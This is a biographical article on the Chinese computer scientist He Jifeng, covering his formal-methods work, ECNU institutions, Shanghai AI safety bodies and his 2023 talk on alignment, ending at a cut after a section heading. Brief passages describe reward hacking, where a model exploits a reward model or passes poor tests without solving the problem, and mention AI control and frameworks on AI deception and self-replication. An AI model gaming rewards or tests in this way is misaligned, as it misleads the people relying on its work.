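# He Jifeng's role in trustworthy computing and AI safety in Shanghai

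## The software school and the trustworthy computing laboratory, to 2016

He Jifeng (何积丰, born in Shanghai in August 1943) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on mathematical methods for showing that software does what it should. He was the first dean of the software school at East China Normal University (ECNU) in Shanghai, directed a city laboratory for trustworthy computing, and in 2019 became director of a Shanghai expert committee on the safety and security of artificial intelligence. By then he had worked on program correctness for more than thirty years.

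He Jifeng graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in 1965 and joined ECNU the same year as a teaching assistant. In 1983 or 1984 (accounts differ), he went to Oxford at the invitation of Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who led the university's Programming Research Group. He stayed until 1998 but kept his position at ECNU, which made him a full professor in 1986 while he was working mostly at Oxford. He then moved to Macau as a senior researcher at the United Nations University's International Institute for Software Technology, and then returned to Shanghai. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2005. His habit of holding two posts at once may explain some of the confusion about later dates.

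### Programs as statements

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system must do and proving that it does it. The proving part, called formal verification, shows that a program satisfies a stated property for every input covered, whereas testing checks only some inputs. At Oxford, He Jifeng worked from 1989 on a European project named Provably Correct Systems, whose members wanted to prove every step correct, from a customer's requirements to the code that the machine runs. Much of his work there concerned compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. An error in that translation can make the machine code violate a property that was proved for the source code.

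That work led to *Unifying Theories of Programming* (1998), the book he wrote with Hoare. Computer scientists could describe what a program means as a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs, as the series of steps a machine takes, or through algebraic laws that specify which programs are interchangeable. Hoare and He Jifeng set out a framework for linking these descriptions, so that a researcher could show that two descriptions of the same programming language were consistent.

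The framework treats a program as a predicate, a statement that is true or false of what an observer can see. The name x stands for a variable's value when the program starts, and x′ for its value when the program finishes. The instruction "add one to x" becomes x′ = x + 1, with every other variable unchanged. A specification is also a predicate, and a program meets it if the program's predicate implies the specification's for all values of the variables. This relation is called refinement.

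One thing is still missing, because a program may never finish at all. Hoare and He Jifeng therefore added two further observations: ok, which is true if the program has started, and ok′, which is true if it has finished. With these they defined a "design", written P ⊢ Q:

P ⊢ Q means (ok ∧ P) ⇒ (ok′ ∧ Q)

If the program starts when the precondition P holds, it must finish, and the postcondition Q must be true when it does.

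Take the doors of a train. An engineer might begin with this specification:

speed = 0 ⊢ door′ = open

The specification sensibly requires the controller to open the doors when the train is standing still, but it requires nothing when the train is moving. A controller that opens the doors whenever it runs, at any speed, is therefore a correct implementation. Its behaviour is true ⊢ door′ = open, which unpacks to ok ⇒ (ok′ ∧ door′ = open). If the program has started and speed = 0, it finishes with the doors open, which is all the specification requires. The specification also allows this controller to open the doors at 80 kilometres an hour, because the precondition is then false, and an implication with a false first half is true no matter what the doors do. A controller that opened the doors at a standstill but froze whenever the train was moving would also be correct.

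The engineer can close the gap by adding a second requirement:

true ⊢ (speed > 0 ⇒ door′ = closed)

The precondition is now "true", so the controller has to finish in every case, and if the train was moving it must finish with the doors shut. The careless controller fails because its own statement allows the program to start and finish with speed at 80 and the doors open at the end, which the new requirement forbids. The statement therefore does not imply the requirement. A controller that opens the doors when speed = 0 and closes them otherwise satisfies both designs, and the proof covers every speed at once.

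Even this pair is incomplete, because "speed" refers to the speed when the program starts. A train that begins to roll while the controller is running may therefore end up moving with its doors open. Ruling that out also takes a requirement on speed′. Formal verification establishes that the program matches the specification, but somebody may still have written down the wrong specification.

In a 2002 letter of recommendation, Hoare credited He Jifeng with formalising the book's definitions, choosing its axioms and proving its theorems, and described his own part as discussing the goals and writing much of the English prose. People write generously in such letters, but this one is unusually specific about who did what. Other researchers took up the framework and have held a series of symposia on it since 2006.

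### The software school

East China Normal University (ECNU) says it founded its Software Institute, now the Software Engineering Institute, in January 2002, with He Jifeng as first dean. The institute was among China's first 35 "model" software schools, which were meant to train software engineers for industry. According to an earlier ECNU account, it was the only one at a teacher-training university.

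Some biographies date his appointment to 2001, others to 2002, and some say he returned to Shanghai only in 2005. The first two dates are compatible, since a university may name a dean before a school opens. The third is wrong if it means that he had no part in running the school before then, because East China Normal University's *21st International Summer School on Trustworthy Software* (2025) credits him, as founding dean, with starting that yearly course for graduate students and young researchers in 2004. He may have held the Macau post alongside the deanship until 2005, as he had done with Oxford, but that is a guess. January 2002 is the safest date for the start of his deanship.

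The end date of his deanship is also a little unclear. The deanship is usually dated from 2002 to 2019, the year Tongji University in Shanghai appointed him a distinguished professor, but the school was merged during that period. In 2016 he became dean of a combined School of Computer Science and Software Engineering. The school's newsletter for the last quarter of that year, East China Normal University's *计算机科学与软件工程学院简报* (2016), records his work as dean. On 21 December he handed out research awards at a staff meeting, where Wang Changbo, an executive deputy dean, read out the awards. Two days later he met students to hear their complaints about study and daily life. The newsletter also lists honours that the combined school won for 2015, so the merger probably came before his appointment.

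ECNU later had a separate software school again. In October 2021, Xinmin Weekly (2021) called He Jifeng the school's founding dean in an article on the control-software project that won Shanghai's 2019 special prize for scientific and technological progress.

### The key laboratory and the national centre

The Shanghai Key Laboratory of Trustworthy Computing (上海市高可信计算重点实验室) was approved in November 2007 and passed its acceptance inspection in July 2009, according to East China Normal University's page *National Engineering Research Center for Trustworthy Embedded Software (under construction)*. It was set up to study the theory of trustworthy computing, platforms for building trustworthy software, and applications in aerospace, ocean engineering and finance. ECNU does not say who paid to set up the laboratory, but it lists six projects funded by the state's 973 programme for basic research,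 six by the 863 programme for high technology, 21 by the National Natural Science Foundation, 12 by Shanghai's science and technology commission and four by other Shanghai bodies. The staff included 18 professors and one member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

He Jifeng's time as the laboratory's director is the least certain part of the record. The sources support only that he held the post for some period after November 2007. Biographies list the directorship among his former posts without giving years. The December 2016 newsletter reports that he attended a meeting of the laboratory's academic committee, which the computer scientist Zhou Chaochen chaired, and that Zhu Huibiao, the executive deputy director, presented the year's work, but it does not name the director. An executive deputy usually handles a laboratory's daily running under a more senior figure, so He Jifeng may still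 have been director then.

The Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *2017 年上海市重点实验室评估结果* (2017), a list of ratings for the city's key laboratories, places the trustworthy computing laboratory among three rated "excellent" in the information field. Two other ECNU laboratories in the same field received "good".

The National Engineering Research Center for Trustworthy Embedded Software came later and had a more industrial purpose. Embedded software runs inside machines such as trains, cars and reactor control systems, where a fault can injure people. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the centre in 2013, and ECNU founded it with the 32nd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned electronics company. The institute contributed its ReWorks operating system for embedded devices, and ECNU contributed its methods for modelling and checking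 software. ECNU says the results have been used in fields including rail, cars, nuclear power, aerospace and military electronics.

He Jifeng was the centre's chief scientist. East China Normal University's *National Engineering Research Center for Trustworthy Embedded Software Passed Inspection* (2017) reports that the centre was founded in April 2013 and passed the ministry's inspection on 5 September 2017. The notice names him as chief scientist but does not give his dates in the post. Biographies now list this post, too, as a former one.

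He had a smaller role in a fourth body, an engineering research centre for designing software and hardware together. The Ministry of Education approved it in October 2007, and he chaired its second technical committee. The other three that ECNU lists are a Shanghai centre for software in networked devices (2012) and two international ventures (both 2015), whose partners included Leiden University and the Dutch mathematics institute CWI. All three date from his years as dean, but ECNU mentions no post for him in them.

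### The national research plan

In late 2007 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's main funder of basic science, launched a ten-year research plan on the foundations of trustworthy software, with He Jifeng as chief scientist. The plan funded other people's research, and through it he had his widest influence in this period. He is also the first author of its closing review, *“可信软件基础研究”重大研究计划结题综述* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2018).

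The review defines trustworthy software as software whose behaviour and results always match what people expect, and which keeps providing its service under interference. This is broader than correctness in the train-door example. He and colleagues give three examples of failure: the first Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because of a data-conversion error; a breakdown at the Tokyo Stock Exchange after a software upgrade in 2005; and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. A proof about preconditions and postconditions could have caught the Ariane error. WannaCry was an attack, so a proof would have helped only if the specification's writer had thought of such an adversary. In practice, then, trustworthy software means software whose safety, reliability and correctness are backed by evidence, and proof is one of several kinds.

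The plan's four questions follow that broad reading: how to measure and model trustworthiness, how to build and verify trustworthy software, how to monitor and control it as it changes, and how to build a computing environment that users can trust. Only the second is mainly about formal verification. The planners scheduled theory for 2008 to 2011, core techniques for 2008 to 2012, and trials for 2010 to 2013. The trials were meant to cover core modules of around ten thousand lines of code in aerospace and network applications of around a million lines in finance and government.

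The plan's total budget is not public and can't be estimated reliably, but it must have been well above the roughly 33 million yuan offered in the first year. The foundation's call for that year, *重大研究计划“可信软件基础研究”2007年度项目指南* (2007), offered funding for some 40 exploratory projects at no less than 500,000 yuan each and about five larger ones at two to three million each, all lasting three years. In all, the plan supported 102 projects, of which 73 were exploratory, 24 were larger "key" projects and five were "integration" projects. The first call had described integration projects as the best funded type and reserved them for later.

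He and colleagues report 2,641 journal papers, 236 Chinese patents granted and 12 national science awards, and they count six participants whom China's two national academies elected as members. Such figures show that a lot of people did a lot of work. Some of the particular results are more telling:

- Researchers found a security weakness in the interface of TPM 2.0, an international standard for the security chips in computers, and the finding led to a change in the standard.
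- In the space programme, reviewers moved from a qualitative verdict on finished flight software to a graded numerical score, and engineers used the plan's tools on software for missions including the Chang'e lunar probes.
- For railways, a team designed a communication controller chip that replaced foreign products, and a prototype system for driving freight locomotives economically had run on real trains for over a year.
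- Electronic tax systems that used the methods went four years without a major accident, across more than 1,000 software versions.

The change to TPM 2.0 is the best evidence of the four because people outside the plan had to accept the finding. The tax record is harder to interpret because the review gives no comparison with similar systems built in the ordinary way. The plan's chief scientist and staff of the foundation that funded the plan also helped write the review.

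They closed by proposing a platform for sharing tools and data, and steady funding for problems that have stayed open for forty years and that reviewers tend to mark down as not new enough. They also proposed another ten-year plan, on the trustworthiness of "intelligent" software, which would combine formal methods with methods that learn from data. He Jifeng later edited a book-length account of the original plan, *The Fundamental Research for Trustworthy Software* (2024).

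He also led an "innovative research group", which the same foundation funds through a grant to an established team. ECNU says the software school has one such group but does not publish its dates or budget. He served as chief scientist on projects under the 973 and 863 programmes.

### What he founded and what came later

The software school now has four departments: software science and technology, embedded software and intelligent systems, secure and trustworthy theories and technologies, and industrial software. Around 2021 it had three, one of them for cryptography and network security, so the departments for trustworthy theories and industrial software were created after He Jifeng's deanship. The Dishui Lake International Software Engineering Institute also came later. East China Normal University (ECNU) set it up in June 2024 with the authorities and a state developer in Shanghai's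 Lin-gang free-trade area. The school's research directions still include formal methods, verification and safety-critical embedded systems, alongside newer subjects such as software built on large AI models, robotics and blockchain. ECNU's *软件工程*, a description of the doctoral programme, lists the ability to develop trustworthy AI and to design trustworthy industrial control software among its training aims.

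ECNU's standing in software engineering rose during his deanship and kept rising afterwards. The Ministry of Education ranked the university sixth in China in the subject in 2012 and in the top five per cent in 2016. ShanghaiRanking, which uses a different method, placed it fifth in 2019, second from 2020 to 2022 and first from 2023 to 2025. The first-place rankings all came at least four years after he left, and a department's ranking is weak evidence of any one member's contribution.

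The documents name him as a founder only of the software school, as its first dean, and of the summer school, which reached its twenty-first session in 2025. They record him as director and chief scientist at the key laboratory and the national centre, but do not show whose idea either body was.

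## Advisory posts and public statements on AI safety, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017, as the national plan on trustworthy software neared its end, He Jifeng took part in session S36 of the Xiangshan Science Conferences, a series of small scientific meetings. According to the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he was the first person in China to propose "trustworthy AI", and he did so at that session. The white paper is by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the online retailer JD.com. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published an English translation. CAICT released the paper at the 2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai, as He Wei reported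 in the China Daily article *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021).

### Trustworthy AI

Trustworthy AI means AI systems that are themselves reliable, explainable, fair and protective of privacy. The Chinese word for "trustworthy", 可信, also appears in the name of He Jifeng's earlier research plan, and reliability carries over from trustworthy software. The other three qualities reflect a difference in how engineers build the systems. A programmer can write down what a train-door controller must do, but nobody can write down in full what a road sweeper looks like to a camera. Engineers therefore train a system on examples, which leaves them with no written rule to check it against.

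*中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, a survey of AI ethics and governance research in China, mentions a fatal crash in which a Tesla's automatic driving system failed to recognise another vehicle. It also gives the example of lending software that turns down some applicants because of a biased judgement. The lending software may run just as its programmers intended, so correctness in the older sense is not enough.

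What He Jifeng himself meant by the phrase in 2017 is less certain, because the conference's own record of the session has not been found. The research plan on "intelligent" software that he and his colleagues proposed in 2018 fits the white paper's account but does not show what he said at the meeting.

The credit is also fairly weak evidence that he came first. It appeared more than three and a half years after the event, and it covers only China. *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”* (王, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeats the 2017 date but gives no source, so the two statements may not be independent. The State Council's national AI plan, published in July 2017, had already stressed managing AI to make it reliable. He Jifeng may well have been the first to use the exact phrase at a Chinese scientific meeting, but showing this would require a search of what Chinese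 researchers wrote before November 2017. In his favour, the date is early by international standards too. The European Commission's expert group published its guidelines for trustworthy AI only in April 2019, and the G20 adopted its AI principles that June.

It is harder to show that the 2017 talk influenced the white paper than that it came first. The white paper lists five characteristics of trustworthiness: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness. Matt Sheehan, who analysed it in MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), found that the list matches one from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and is close to the OECD's definition. The white paper also reviews dozens of foreign initiatives. It could have included the same five characteristics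 without the 2017 talk.

CAICT continued to use the concept. It had started a "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" programme for companies' products in April 2021, and its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) lists the white paper among the work it builds on. CAICT's part in spreading the idea is therefore well documented, but the only evidence of He Jifeng's part is a one-line credit.

### The 2019 committee

On 2 July 2019 Shanghai set up the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee and made He Jifeng its director. The main source is a notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). The city built the committee on the existing Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Expert Committee, of which He Jifeng was also a member at some point.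 Jiang Changjun, then president of Donghua University in Shanghai, was deputy director. The commission describes the other members only as experts from universities, research institutes and companies. The Shanghai Cyber Network Security Industry Innovation Research Institute handled the committee's daily business as its secretariat.

Chen Mingbo, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, told the first meeting that the committee would work on medium- and long-term strategy, the evaluation of major projects, security practice in important fields of application, and research on frontier topics. These are advisory tasks, and the commission mentions no power to inspect a company, hold back a product or fine anyone. The members also discussed regulation, legal support, safeguards, research and international cooperation, but the notice records no resulting rule.

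They did issue an "Initiative for Artificial Intelligence Security Development in Shanghai", which the commission called a declaration "to the whole country and the world". It has eight objectives:

- readiness for the future
- a focus on people
- clarity about who is responsible
- protection of privacy
- fairness in algorithms
- transparent supervision
- peaceful use
- openness to cooperation

About two weeks earlier, a committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology had published eight national principles for "responsible" AI. Both lists include fairness, privacy, responsibility and open cooperation, but only Shanghai's includes "peaceful use". The commission says the initiative drew on the consensus in China and abroad, which would help explain the overlap.

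The committee's English name uses the word "security", but the Chinese word, 安全, covers both security and safety. In English, security usually means protection against attackers, while safety means that a system does no harm, whether or not anybody attacks it. The initiative was broader than cybersecurity, since its stated starting points included protecting humanity's future, although the phrase "industry security" and the choice of secretariat both suggest a cybersecurity panel. When Chinese institutions published a set of AI commitments in 2025, they translated 安全 as "security and safety" in the bilingual text that CAICT released.

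At the founding meeting, He Jifeng also opened a worldwide call for papers and practical cases on AI security, with results due at WAIC later that summer. No later activity by the committee has come to light, and it is not known whether it still meets. The best hint that it lasted beyond its first year is an undated directory biography that gives "director of the Shanghai AI safety committee" as a current post. The biography lists a publication from October 2021, so someone updated it after that date. However, biographies often keep titles long after the work has stopped, and a committee can exist for years without meeting.

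### The 2023 talk on alignment

He Jifeng's fullest documented statement on AI safety is a talk at the Bund Summit (外滩大会), a technology conference that opened in Shanghai on 7 September 2023. The source is a summary, not a transcript, by 徐 (2023) in the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao, titled *AI不但改变生活，也为科学研究带来更多可能*. He Jifeng compared the mood of the time, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, to life in an early, dark forest, where risks seem to lie in wait everywhere but nobody can see them.

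He began with privacy. He argued that large models differ from earlier AI because they show signs of general ability and have spread very quickly into all areas of work and daily life. Private information can leak while developers train a model or while people use it, and users may have to give up either their privacy or the service. Because the models generate new text, leaks also take more forms and become harder to prevent. The newspaper gives no example of this last point, but a language model may repeat a phone number from its training text or piece together where a person works from scattered remarks. A database can leak only the records put into it, and its owner can delete them, whereas a language model has no single record to delete.

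His answer was alignment, which he defined as agreement between a system's goals and human values, so that the system serves its designers' interests and expectations and causes no unexpected harm. But human values and the designers' interests can conflict. For example, a company that earns money from personal data may want its assistant to collect more of it than users would like. The assistant could then serve its designers' interests while failing to act in line with human values.

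He Jifeng then compared AI to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King in the Ming-dynasty novel *Journey to the West*, and the newspaper used the comparison in its sub-heading. The Monkey King is enormously powerful and hard to govern, and he wears a band around his head that tightens painfully when his master, the monk Tang Sanzang, recites a spell. He Jifeng said that alignment is that spell for AI, and that it ensures nobody can use the technology however they please.

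The image is memorable but fits his own definition badly. The band punishes the Monkey King for acting on his own but does not give him the monk's goals. This is closer to what AI researchers call control, which means keeping a system in check whatever its goals are. Preventing people from using a technology as they please concerns a third matter, misuse. One episode in the novel suits the talk very well. A demon disguises herself as a human, and the Monkey King sees through her and strikes her down. The monk, who has been fooled, recites the spell to punish him, so the restraint works perfectly even though the person in charge of it is wrong.

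### Two ways to train a model

He Jifeng named reinforcement learning from feedback as the technical route to alignment. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. He distinguished two versions, which differ in where the score comes from.

In the first, people supply the feedback. Suppose a user asks a model for a private person's home address. The model writes two replies: A gives the address and B politely refuses. A human rater picks B. Developers collect many thousands of such choices, far too few to cover everything users might ask, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It gives each reply a number r, and the usual formula turns the difference into a probability:

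P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If r(B) = 1 and r(A) = −1, the gap is 2 and the predicted probability is about 0.88. If raters in fact choose the refusal 95 times in 100, training widens the gap to about 2.9, where prediction and behaviour agree. The developers then let the language model write new replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to maximise the average of

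r(reply) − β × log(p_new(reply) / p_old(reply))

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gave the reply before and after the adjustment, and β sets the weight of the second term, which penalizes drifting away from the original model. Without this penalty, the language model tends to find strange text that the reward model scores highly but that no person would like.

The second version starts from principles that developers write, such as "Prefer the reply that reveals less about private individuals." The language model again produces replies A and B, but another model reads the principle and ranks them. These rankings replace the human choices, and the remaining steps can stay the same. Anthropic, an American AI company, had published a method of this kind in December 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. According to 徐, He Jifeng called the automatic ranking "initial",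 which may mean that he expected people to check it afterwards. Ranking by principle is cheaper than paying raters, and outsiders can read the principles and object to them. However, the rankings depend on how a model interprets principles that may be badly worded.

He Jifeng concluded that the methods people use to train AI systems must align with human values, as must the systems themselves. The newspaper reports this in only one sentence, but it was his best point. Raters who reward confident answers without checking them will teach a model to sound confident. A principle against revealing personal details, taken literally, could lead a model to refuse to give a patient a clinic's phone number. In both cases the training succeeds but the result is bad, which was also the problem with the careless specification for the train doors. Training is weaker than proof in one respect, because it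 does not guarantee how a model that has learned from ranked examples will handle the next request.

By 2026 developers commonly combine the two routes, and some train directly on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, they also use rewards a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests. This removes the rater's errors of judgement, but the difficulty He Jifeng described remains, because a model can learn to pass a poor test without solving the problem.

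### Other posts, and the 2026 statements

Tongji University appointed He Jifeng to its transport engineering college in 2019, according to the directory biography. The college suited his research plan, which had dealt with railway control, though it is an unexpected place for an adviser on AI. He kept his ties to ECNU, which had made him one of its first tenured professors in 2002, and newspapers still introduced him by that title in 2026. His name is also associated with the Shanghai Huake Zhigu AI research institute, but the biography does not mention it, and his position and dates there are unclear. His only documented role in WAIC is the 2019 call for cases and papers. He may have spoken at other sessions, since the conference now has more than 100 smaller forums a year.

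After the Bund Summit, his next firmly dated statement is from 30 October 2026, when he was 83. He spoke at the AI session of the World Laureates Forum, a meeting of prize-winning scientists, and much of his talk concerned education. According to 羊城派's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026), he accepted that AI can do more and more of the complex work that once required professional researchers. He said people used to learn so that they could produce answers, and now they need the same knowledge as an "inner ruler" for checking AI's answers. He wanted students to practise defining problems, verifying AI output and making moral judgements. He recommended debugging exercises and fault injection, in which a teacher plants errors in a working system for students to find.

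His claim that AI has trouble defining real research questions on its own may become outdated, but the case for checking AI output does not depend on it. However good a system becomes, people who rely on its output need to check it against a standard that does not come from the same system, and fluent text makes errors harder to notice.

He said that AI should never be a black box, and that people should be able to explain what a system does, verify it, and trace who is responsible when something goes wrong. 王 adds that he wanted developers to build trustworthiness into the whole process of making AI, and to use formal methods together with alignment techniques to put safeguards in place early. This is the clearest evidence that he sees the two halves of his career as one subject. Neither account explains how formal methods and alignment techniques would work together. A large language model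 has billions of numerical parameters and no written specification for most of what it does, so a proof about the whole model is not feasible for now. Proofs about its output are more realistic, at least when the output is a computer program.

### Shanghai's present AI safety bodies

Another Shanghai institution, Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a project of that kind. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of that year's WAIC by a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, describes the laboratory's "SafeWork" projects. SafeWork-V1 applies formal verification to code that AI agents write. SafeWork-R1 is a model given additional reinforcement learning for safety, a later form of the training He Jifeng described in 2023. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has argued since 2024 for a "45-degree law", under which safety should advance in proportion to capability.

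The laboratory also wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, so Concordia is not a disinterested reviewer. The framework sets red lines and early warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception by AI systems and self-replication, and a companion report describes tests of 18 large models against them. He Jifeng's documented statements deal with privacy, opacity and misuse, and hardly mention systems that escape human control.

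The laboratory is a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a national network whose listed address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CnAISDA started in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. They found few signs that it tests models itself, although some members do. They name the former diplomat Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan as its leading figures.

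On 26 July 2025 CnAISDA hosted WAIC's session on development and safety, the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. Members launched a framework of seven voluntary commitments there, which 22 companies had signed. The framework is more specific than Shanghai's 2019 initiative, which refers to "transparent supervision". Companies agree to publish what a model can do, where it applies and what its limits are, to name a person responsible for safety, and to have specialists try to break a model before its release. Concordia AI found the companies' published accounts of their own practice rather generic, so the improvement on the 2019 initiative is so far mostly in the wording.

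A third body, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG), does belong to Shanghai. It began work at the opening of WAIC 2025, and its executive director is Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University, according to the editor's note to Chen (2026), in *AI for good, co-creating the future*. CGAIG's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) describes its forum on AI governance and sustainable development at WAIC on 17 July 2026.

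No documented link between He Jifeng and any of the three has come to light. Neither Concordia AI nor CAICT names him in its account of WAIC 2025. The closest he comes to one is through CAICT, which credited him in 2021, belongs to CnAISDA and led the work on the seven commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory's interest in formal verification need not have come from him, since computer scientists in many countries were trying to apply such methods to AI by then.

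## Students and research groups, from control software to AI

He Jifeng could have influenced other researchers by supervising them as students, hiring or leading them as colleagues, writing papers with them, or founding an institution where they work. These kinds of influence are easy to confuse because the same names often appear at the same institution. But a dean may hire a professor who already has an established research subject, and a laboratory's newest students may never have met its former director. The evidence is good for joint papers, fair for posts and poor for supervision.

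### Two prizes for control software

On 19 May 2020 Shanghai presented its science and technology awards for 2019. The city chose 308 winners from 835 nominations, and He Jifeng's team received one of three special prizes, as 张 reported for the Shanghai news site Kankanews. The team's winning project concerned software that controls major industrial equipment, such as spacecraft and trains.

The team built mathematical models of such software and verified properties of the models. It also simulated and tested programs together with the physical machines they control, scored their trustworthiness on several attributes under uncertain conditions, and built tools for the whole process. Proof was one method among several, as it had been in the national research plan. According to Xinmin Weekly, the practical difficulties include customer requirements that can run to several hundred pages, varying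 network delays, and slow, expensive international certification.

Most claims about how the project's results have been used come from the winners' side. East China Normal University's notice, *Academician He Jifeng and his team won the 2019 Shanghai Science and Technology Awards* (2020), mentions "many important space missions" but gives no number. Shine's *Hairy crabs to trains* adds the launch of the Fengyun-4 weather satellite and the docking of Shenzhou-8 with the Tiangong-1 space laboratory. Xinmin Weekly gives a figure of more than 50 space missions, from Shenzhou-7 to Fengyun-4, but names no source for it. He Jifeng told the magazine that the project's results had helped make driverless trains possible on the Shanghai metro.

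"Used in a mission" could mean that engineers proved properties of the main flight program, or that they ran one tool on one component. The railway claims are a little more specific. The team had worked with CASCO, a railway signalling company, since 2012, and the magazine reports that the team's methods were used in Shanghai's Line 17 and the light railway in Addis Ababa. The project team also says that nearly a thousand software specialists went from the project to almost a hundred companies. If so, the project had a large effect on training, but these specialists were not necessarily He Jifeng's students.

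A separate aerospace project, on the trustworthiness of embedded software in spacecraft, won a first prize from Beijing, also for 2019. Pu Geguang and Chen Yixiang's team at ECNU's software school carried it out with an aerospace institute known as Institute 502. Next to its account of the project, the magazine quotes an unnamed person who credits "Academician He's formal methods" with cutting testing from one or two months to between three and five days. If the quotation refers to this project, it is evidence that colleagues used his methods, but not that he shared the prize.

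### Two papers he co-authored

*FREPA* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2023), a paper about aircraft and spacecraft requirements, describes eight years of work with a Chinese aircraft-engine maker and the China Academy of Space Technology. The team had presented it at a conference in 2020. He Jifeng, Pu Geguang and Su Ting were among the co-authors.

The researchers began by teaching engineers the traditional formal notations, but the engineers gave up after three months. The researchers then built a Microsoft Word template in which an engineer fills in the system's modes, the calculations it performs in each mode and the conditions for changing mode. A tool turns the completed template into a formal model.

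In one of their examples, an engine in "slow" mode should change to one mode if its rotor speed N2 is below 500, and to another if N2 is above 200. At N2 = 300 both conditions hold, so the engine would have to enter two modes at once. The tool finds such errors automatically with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The tool also draws diagrams for engineers to review, simulates the model and generates test cases.

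Feng and colleagues applied the method to seven spacecraft control systems and two aircraft-engine systems. They report finding five to ten fatal requirement errors per system, and say that modelling and checking took two to three months instead of four to six. Because of confidentiality, the researchers worked through only two of the nine systems themselves, and their industrial partners did the rest. One of the two was an engine system with a 128-page specification containing 1,200 variables.

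Some of this work relies on simulation, which can find errors but cannot rule out rare failures as a proof can. The tool ran many simulations to check whether a spacecraft would settle into a stable position, and it did so in 92 per cent of them after 5,000 control cycles. Another property, that the system would eventually move from one mode to any of three others and stay there, held in none of the runs. The engineers traced that failure to an incorrectly initialised variable.

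The other paper is further from formal methods. In *An Empirical Study of Functional Bugs in Android Apps*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied 399 faults that made apps do the wrong thing without crashing, taken from eight popular open-source apps. He Jifeng, Pu and Su were again co-authors. Two researchers classified the faults independently, in batches of 40, and then compared their labels.

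The researchers could identify the cause of 393 faults. Ordinary programming errors accounted for 57 per cent and problems specific to Android for 42 per cent. One of the two most common causes, with 62 faults, was a case that the programmer had not provided for. In an email app, for instance, a message with no body text vanished from the sent folder. They used their findings to build RegDroid, a differential testing tool that compares how two versions of a program behave and treats a difference as a possible fault. It found 14 faults in five apps. Ten were new, and the developers fixed all ten. The programme of ISSTA (2023), a conference on software testing, lists the study as a distinguished paper.

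The two papers show that He Jifeng kept publishing on practical problems with younger colleagues after his deanship, but not how he and his colleagues divided the work.

### Colleagues, co-authors and possible students

Zhao Yongxin comes closest to being a documented student of He Jifeng. According to the faculty page at East China Normal University, Zhao completed a doctoral thesis on "signal calculus" at the software school in May 2012. A year earlier, Zhao had published a paper on the same subject with He Jifeng as sole co-author. It looks very much as if He Jifeng was Zhao's supervisor, but the page doesn't list one, so only the joint authorship is certain. They wrote several papers together between 2008 and 2015, and Zhao joined the school's staff in 2014, while He Jifeng was dean.

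Zhao now lists trustworthy AI first among three research interests, ahead of trustworthy software and formal methods. Zhao's group has published on defending image classifiers against inputs altered to fool them, and on generating such inputs for language systems. He Jifeng is not a co-author of these papers. Zhao's career followed the same path as He Jifeng's, but many other formal methods researchers also turned to AI in those years.

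Chen Yixiang, a colleague of He Jifeng, took a doctorate at Sichuan University in 1995 and joined the software school at East China Normal University (ECNU) as a professor and vice-dean in January 2007, according to the university. From 2008 to 2010 Chen held a National Natural Science Foundation grant for measuring the trustworthiness of software. The grant's subject and dates fit the national plan that He Jifeng led, although the faculty page does not list it as part of that plan. Chen later co-wrote a survey of ways to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems (2023) and an article on logical reasoning for large language models (2024).

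Pu Geguang has written with He Jifeng since at least 2008 and also co-wrote the national plan's closing review. FREPA lists Pu's affiliation as Shanghai Trusted Industrial Control Platform, a company, so this work also has links outside the university. Su Ting co-wrote both papers described above and was a corresponding author of the Android study, whose first author was an ECNU student. Su now supervises doctoral students at the school. The documents show that Pu and Su wrote with He Jifeng, but not that he supervised either of them.

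Zhu Huibiao was a co-author of He Jifeng's and, as executive deputy director of the key laboratory, a senior colleague. Zhu co-edited a volume of essays for He's seventieth birthday in 2013, according to dblp's *70th Birthday*, an entry in a computer science bibliography. Zhao contributed a chapter. Such volumes are good evidence of professional friendship and shared subjects, but their contributors need not be former students. *Theories of Programming and Formal Methods*, the volume for his eightieth birthday edited by Bowen, Li and Xu, has a section on Oxford with papers by colleagues and co-authors. dblp's *80th Birthday* lists three chapters under "Jifeng He's Research Influence". One is an overview of his career that Zhu co-wrote, and the other two concern theories of programming and software development. His colleagues evidently saw his main influence in those two subjects rather than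 in AI.

### Proving that a network keeps its decision

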